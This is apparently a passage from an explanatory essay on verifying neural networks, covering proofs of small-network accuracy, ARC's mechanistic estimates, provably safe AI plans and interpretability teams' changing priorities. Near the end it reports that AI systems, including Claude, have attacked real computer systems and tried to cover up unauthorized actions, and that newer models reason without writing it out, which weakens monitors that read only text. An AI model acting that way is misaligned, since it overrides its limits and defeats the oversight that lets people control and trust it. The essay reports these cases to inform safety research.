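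Wu and colleagues found that the hidden units often form a symmetrical pattern. In a network that followed the pattern exactly, changing the input would only shuffle the output scores, so the correct answer would have the same lead on every input, and one run would be enough to find it. The proof constructs this idealized network, bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized scores on each input, and counts the inputs on which the lead is larger than that bound.

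The 100 networks trained for the study had an average accuracy of 100%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations guaranteed nothing for any network.

Wu and colleagues found that many of the failures came from networks that did not follow the pattern, for instance because some of the necessary units were missing. For the 55 networks without such faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

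Interventions were less informative. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that earlier researchers had used to test their explanation, but on a network that the explanation could not fit. The results still favored the explanation. However, a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

### Automating the proofs

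People had to devise each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general method for such proofs based on crosscoders, which describe the activations in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. Once someone has written the argument, it should apply to any model that has a crosscoder.

The proof treats each feature as if it acted alone and bounds the error this causes. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature at each unit accounted on average for only 30% of the total feature strength there. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 60%, and it still reproduced the activations almost as well. The bounds are informative for a single feedforward layer, but for the whole model they are still too loose to guarantee anything.

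Language models may be able to do some of this work. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could analyze the weights with its own programs but could run a network at most 50 times. It solved all 448 problems whose answers depend only on the weights, including 15 verification problems, and some of its solutions used exact proofs. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on problems about networks trained on data, and most of those problems also depended on how the network would behave on real data that Astra had not seen.

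### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, now pursues a less strict goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes estimating how a network behaves by reasoning from its structure, without proving that the estimate is right. Such a mechanistic estimate assumes that small errors don't reinforce one another unless something in the explanation suggests that they do. For the 1,000 errors above, it would give a typical total of about 0.3 instead of the worst case of 10.

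The main purpose is to estimate the chance of failures too rare to find by testing. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 10^-18. Estimating that chance by running the whole system would take about 10^18 random inputs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

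The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger sets off all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have to rule out such a trigger, but a mechanistic estimate can miss it.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, that an algorithm could use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The result would be an estimate rather than a proof, and the explanation need not be a program that people can read, since only the algorithm has to use it.

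So far, ARC has achieved this for some untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied feedforward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer by their averages, variances, correlations and more complex statistics, then calculates how the next layer changes these. For example, if the input to a ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is about 0.4. The method resembles bound propagation but tracks typical values instead of extreme ones.

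For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, with about as much computation as sampling N inputs.

Trained networks are harder because training can make some of the complex statistics important, and the method drops most of these. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests building an explanation during training to identify which ones to keep, but ARC has not yet worked out how to do this. Depth is another difficulty. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), written for a competition that ARC ran that year, describes an attempt to make the method stable in deeper networks.

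### A network with 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases for understanding networks completely. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these that ARC describes has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its ReLUs divide the plane of possible inputs into six wedges, and in each wedge the difference between its two output scores is a linear formula. In four wedges it is always right. In the other two, the boundary between its answers should be the line where the two numbers are equal, but it is slightly tilted because two coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The network is wrong only in the thin slivers between the two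 lines, which cover this fraction of the plane:

1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This agrees with the measured error rate, and it takes only a handful of operations instead of tens of thousands of test inputs.

ARC also has a stricter test of understanding, which counts the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking a weight's sign adds one bit to the count, and finding that two coefficients match to 1 part in 2,048 adds 11. The whole explanation comes to about 40 bits. ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly had to select the weights about that precisely.

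Checking every region this way soon becomes impractical because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and the resulting estimate was about as efficient as sampling. This network is the largest that ARC believes it more or less understands.

The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Some of its units are easy to explain. Unit 2 stores the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. After 3, 1 and 5, for example, they hold about 3 and 2. When the next number, x, arrives, unit 2 becomes their sum, 5, which is the largest of the first three numbers, and unit 4 becomes ReLU(x − 5). Three other units compute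 similar quantities, such as the largest number excluding one recent number.

Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But it has 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's units don't correspond to any of them. The descriptions of the first five trained units are only approximate, and the other 11 units are mostly more densely connected. ARC could not combine these findings into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy that was as efficient as sampling, and it invited others to try.

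Readers who attempted the challenge have since described more of the units, partly by observing their behavior instead of deducing it from the weights. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate that meets ARC's standard.

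## Could extraction make the largest AI systems verifiable?

ARC has not fully explained a network with 432 parameters, and the largest language models have many billions. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, nevertheless propose replacing such models with verified code, and expect AI to do most of the work. Their plan amounts to five steps:

1. Train a neural network, which finds an algorithm for the task.
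2. Write a specification. People stay in charge of this step, with help from AI.
3. Have AI convert what the network has learned into ordinary code.
4. Have AI find a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. Check the proof with a small, trusted program, and run the code in place of the network.

Because the code replaces the network, nobody has to bound the difference between them.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are better than other software at learning, but not at running what they have learned. Training can improve a network gradually, because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the error. A search through Python programs has no such gradient to follow. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it about as fast, so they expect no loss of performance from the conversion. The evidence from extracted control policies is mixed. Some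 performed as well as their networks, but the racing programs drove slower laps, and the trees for two simulated robots lost about half the reward.

The code would come with its proof. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is easy. A complete checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore use proofs written by an AI they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro also want computer chips that run only code with a valid proof, which would stop people from running dangerous systems on purpose.

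For step 3, a model could write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or another AI could study the model's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a model may need general human-level ability to write down everything it knows, and some researchers think waiting until then would be too late. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small example of the second approach, similar to the binary addition program that Michaud and colleagues extracted from a network and proved correct.

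Tegmark and Omohundro call their plan the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. They argue that because a computer has finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a powerful adversary may find it. They are right that a violation must exist, since checking every state would prove any property that always holds. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store, so a system can be safe without anyone ever having a usable proof.

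### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of approaches that includes this one. Each has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

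A verifier can check an AI's outputs without extracting a program from the AI. Suppose a neural network proposes schedules for power stations. A verifier could check each schedule against a model of the grid and reject any that might overload a line. Each proof would cover only one schedule, so the network itself could remain a black box.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build something like this. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in tasks such as balancing electricity grids. In November 2025, ARIA dropped the £18 million machine-learning part of the program. Dalrymple, who then led the program, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the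 abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. Ammann, who now directs the program, adds in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The program continues with £59 million in funding and is focusing first on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it now funds teams that use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and another team then tries to break the software. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of power grids and water systems. The firewall would be newly written software, not code extracted from a trained network.

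### Knowledge that may have no short program

A language model stores many separate facts, such as how to spell a surname or which film a joke refers to. Few of these follow from a general rule, so a program that reproduced them would have to store them too. Short programs are also too few to cover every possible set of facts. Of all lists of n yes-or-no answers, fewer than 1 in 1,000 can come from a program more than 10 bits shorter than the list. Real facts are more regular than random lists, but nobody knows how far the facts in a language model can be compressed.

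A long program can be easy to verify if most of it is data. For example, a proof that phone directory software never reveals an unlisted number can hold for any set of entries, even a million of them. For a language model, this works only if extraction can separate the stored facts from the procedures that use them. That separation may be impossible for skills such as judging whether a sentence sounds rude.

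Cognitive scientists had a related dispute in 1988. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John." They took this as evidence that the mind combines symbols according to rules, and argued that a neural network could explain this ability only by implementing a symbolic system. If language models implement one, there is an exact program to recover. Paul Smolensky argued the same year that the precise laws of a network describe the numerical activations of its units, and that symbolic rules only approximate its behavior, much as Newton's laws approximate quantum mechanics. On this view, better extraction tools could reduce the mismatch between the extracted rules and the network but never remove it.

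Small networks offer some support for both views. The transformer that copies strings by looking for a matching earlier token seems to run something close to a symbolic rule. But the network that adds two numbers and takes the remainder works by estimating the area under a curve, so the usual rule for addition can describe its outputs but not its steps. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs code that does the job well, however the network did it. Smolensky's view is therefore a bigger problem for anyone trying to explain a network's steps in symbols than it is for their plan.

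### No agreed definition of harm

Some specifications are easy to write, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But people also want a general-purpose chatbot to be harmless, and harm has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

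Even ordinary software often lacks a full specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes bugs that break a program's implicit rules but rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. The steel-rolling programs had written rules, but a program that did nothing would have satisfied them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing "harm" with narrower conditions that are easier to define. For a self-driving car, these could include traffic laws and a ban on collisions. This is reasonable for a system with one job, but a chatbot can do harm in too many ways for anyone to list.

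They also discuss specifications that use a neural network to recognize concepts such as harm. A proof would then show only that this network never detects harm. Someone would still have to verify that the network recognizes harm correctly, which is the original problem.

### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety before they operate. Such a proof would need a model of what each molecule does in the human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology." Biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

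Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone proves that a policy is safe in the model for n steps. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the policy is at least 99.9% likely to be safe for 1,000 steps. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to 37%. It is hard to find a trustworthy value of ε, especially for situations that have never occurred.

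They also reply that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. If so, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. However, an attacker only needs to predict whether one plan will work, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The accurate model might also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then look for mistakes in the assumptions, though they may still be false.

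People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the proof would have to cover every possibility. This suits a robot that must avoid pedestrians, because pedestrians can only move so fast. For a chatbot, it could rule out most useful answers, since almost any chemistry lesson might help someone make a poison.

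### Code that is too long to read

Even if extraction worked perfectly and turned a language model into ten million lines of clear Python, reading it once at five seconds a line would take about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work. A reader would still have to work out how the lines interact. Much smaller programs already cause this problem. Lee and colleagues could trace individual errors in programs of more than 2,000 lines but could not explain how those programs ranked symbols in general.

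Some recent research is more optimistic about the individual parts of large models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the main evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units, and that they can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that units in the feedforward layers of language models have concise descriptions and predictable activity. If this is right, extraction has a better starting point than many researchers thought. But a description of a unit can't replace it as code could, and millions of descriptions would be as hard to understand as ten million lines of Python.

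A computer can check a proof about code that no person has read, so the code's length does not rule out verification if the specification is complete. But if it has gaps, people need to understand the code well enough to notice faults that nobody thought to forbid.

### What AI-written proofs and code change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro named writing the code and proving it correct as the two hardest steps in producing verified software. AI has since become good at both. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries already had tests that run them on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian software news site, the researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications,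 and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB causes a crash.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines. A typical compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. Nobody has to read all the proofs because a proof checker checks them, so the length of an extracted program is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023.

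AI can also rebuild existing software. Ammann cites a test called MirrorCode, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take people an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This kind of work suits AI because a computer can run both programs and report any differences. A trained network could also serve as the original. An AI could write code, search for inputs on which the code and the network disagree, and keep revising the code.

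But people had already written the toolkit in 16,000 lines, so a program of that length was known to exist. Nobody knows whether a language model has an equivalent program of manageable size. Automatic comparison also measures only how closely the code matches the network on the inputs tried, although that may be enough if the code will replace the network and has its own proof of safety.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of a software toolkit in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, agree that the bugs were real, but note that a proof about the description applies to the software only if the description is accurate. Likewise, a proof about an extracted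 program applies to the network only if the program describes the network accurately. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and models. Ammann also expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

AI can help draft specifications, but it can't settle disagreements about what counts as harm. It may help more with models of the world, especially in engineering, where people can test predictions quickly. Models of the human body or society will probably take longer because they also require slow experiments and data we lack.

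### Interpretability teams change course

Extracting code from a large model's weights depends on interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. Two leading companies have moved away from trying to explain their models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems and measuring the results.

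Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar change on December 3, 2026 (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully by breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

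Investigators urgently need to know why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic therefore also monitors models' internal activity, in some cases with tools that translate it into text. The team does not yet consider these translation tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

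These decisions suggest that two teams with excellent access to large models don't expect to explain one completely in time to make the next few generations safe. They don't prove that complete explanations are impossible, and Cammarata's more hopeful essay appeared only weeks before Lindsey's update.

### Narrower uses that remain practical

Extraction is most promising for small controllers with a few meaningful inputs. An engineer can often specify what such a controller must not do, and can model a machine far more accurately than a human body. The extracted program can then replace the network, as with the toy Pong player, or serve as a backup when the network outputs an unsafe action. The guarantee still depends on the model of the machine and on accurate sensors.

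Engineers can also have an AI write verified software without extracting anything. Firewalls and programs that read files suit this approach because their security requirements are fairly easy to state. Nobody needs to understand the form in which the AI holds its own knowledge, since the proof concerns only the code it writes. Hatfield-Dodds supports building such software but doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI safe. Verified software could not simply replace general-purpose AI, because it would be less competitive.

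Verified code can also limit what a general-purpose model can do. For example, a language model might propose payments while a small program blocks any above a fixed amount. A proof about that program holds whatever the model proposes, as long as every payment has to go through the program. The program can't determine whether a payment below the limit is wise or whether the recipient is a fraud.

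Extraction can still explain particular behaviors within a large model. The verified quote circuit in a GPT-2-sized model shows that proofs about such behaviors are possible, though only for a modified model and a fixed set of prompts. Even extracted code that only roughly copies a model can suggest inputs on which the model might fail.
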